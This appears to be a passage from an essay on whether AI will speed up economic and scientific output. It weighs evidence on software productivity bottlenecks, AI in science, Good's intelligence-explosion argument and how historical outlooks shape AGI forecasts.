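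| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the stages that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In a simplified version with a single stage, equal weights and every quantity starting at 1,

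output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI produces and H is the human effort applied to it. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%. But if AI also multiplies the reviewing by 2.8, output rises by the full 180%. Everything depends on whether people keep the last stage.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in different data. Across 718 firms, coding agents lengthened reviews, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. Either the extra apps are poor or people have no more attention to give them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and its authors expect better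 AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Scenarios for AI in science show how much the gains depend on the human or physical work that remains. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) combines 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in the model, present AI roughly doubles output in computational fields, and output rises up to sixteenfold in the most favourable scenario, where AI takes over every step that isn't physical. In the simplest calculation, where automated work takes no time, the gain is 1 divided by the share of work that remains, so a sixteenfold gain means that one-sixteenth of the work remains. In a field where laboratory work takes half the time, output would only double even if AI did everything else instantly.

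That calculation assumes that each experiment stays as useful as before, and *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) disputes this. AI can compare far more past results than any one person and use them to design a better next experiment. Suppose a laboratory can test ten compounds a year. If AI raises the share that work from one in a hundred to one in ten, the laboratory goes from one success a decade to one a year with the same number of tests.

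Choosing well is difficult, however. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats it as the new constraint, because abundant reasoning produces more candidates than anyone can simulate or test. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) used Claude to apply methods of calculation from physics to ecology, genetics and other fields. Many of the connections it found were correct but uninteresting until specialists directed the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the users they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But all the respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and they still followed up on about a third of the answers.

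These studies count against the simplest form of Good's argument, in which faster thinking directly speeds up everything else. They are weaker evidence about AI research, on which his argument depends. A laboratory tests an idea about AI by training a model, which takes chips and time but no animals or clinical trials. In the autumn of 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is far closer to the 1.3 for software releases than to the 17.3 for lines of code. So AI laboratories seem to have bottlenecks too. Whether these are as hard to overcome as clinical trials will depend on how much of the choosing and checking AI learns to do.

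### Is this a dispute about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of history, and less because they disagree about the technology. They describe three possible worlds. If obstacles multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two multiply at the same rate, growth stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier, leading to a singularity. They think people choose among these worlds on grounds that science can't settle.

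Some evidence supports them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend a conference on AGI probably already think it is coming, so a view of history may have influenced the results unnoticed. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also fits the thesis, since forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

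Technical findings do change people's forecasts, though, which would rarely happen if the thesis were completely right. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast by more than a year because of a single measurement of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Von Hippel refused to take a side until he saw AI do a calculation whose difficulty he understood. People who share an outlook on history can also disagree sharply. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to transform the economy, but they argued at length about how easily one project's improvements would spread to others.

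The thesis fits Kurzweil, who extends one curve from the Big Bang to the 2040s, much better than it fits Good. Fisher and Severini attribute several assumptions to anyone who expects AGI soon, but Good's argument doesn't use two of them, exponential growth and a constant pattern in history. His argument requires that a machine can be intelligent and that each improvement more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next. The second condition is a version of the contest between innovations and obstacles that Fisher and Severini describe, and Demirer and colleagues have begun to measure that contest in one industry. Views of history probably do decide what people expect for 2100, but there is less justification for relying on them to forecast 2030.

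### What would favour each view

Rapid progress on benchmarks can't separate these views, because all four allow for it. Other observations could.

- **Intelligence explosion:** AI's contribution to AI research keeps rising faster than spending on chips and staff, and the time between comparable advances keeps shrinking. One developer pulling far ahead of the rest would favour Yudkowsky's version in particular. A speed-up that settles at about two would count against it.
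- **Next in a series:** growth in total output rises in many countries for several years, with machines doing the work that a shortage of people used to limit. Several competing companies stay close together.
- **Normal technology:** models keep improving, but releases, approved medicines and output per worker rise slowly. The gap between code written and software used survives several more generations of tools.
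- **No theory of what is missing:** developers keep being surprised by what new models can and can't do. A theory that correctly predicted, in writing, which abilities the next models would gain would count heavily against Evans.

Some of this evidence will arrive much sooner than the rest. Researchers can repeat the software study every year, and if newer tools raised releases from 1.3 to 2.5 times the old level, the argument that human bottlenecks will persist would be much weaker. National statistics change slowly, as they did in Britain before 1830, so several more years of ordinary growth would fit a normal technology and the start of a new growth mode about equally well.
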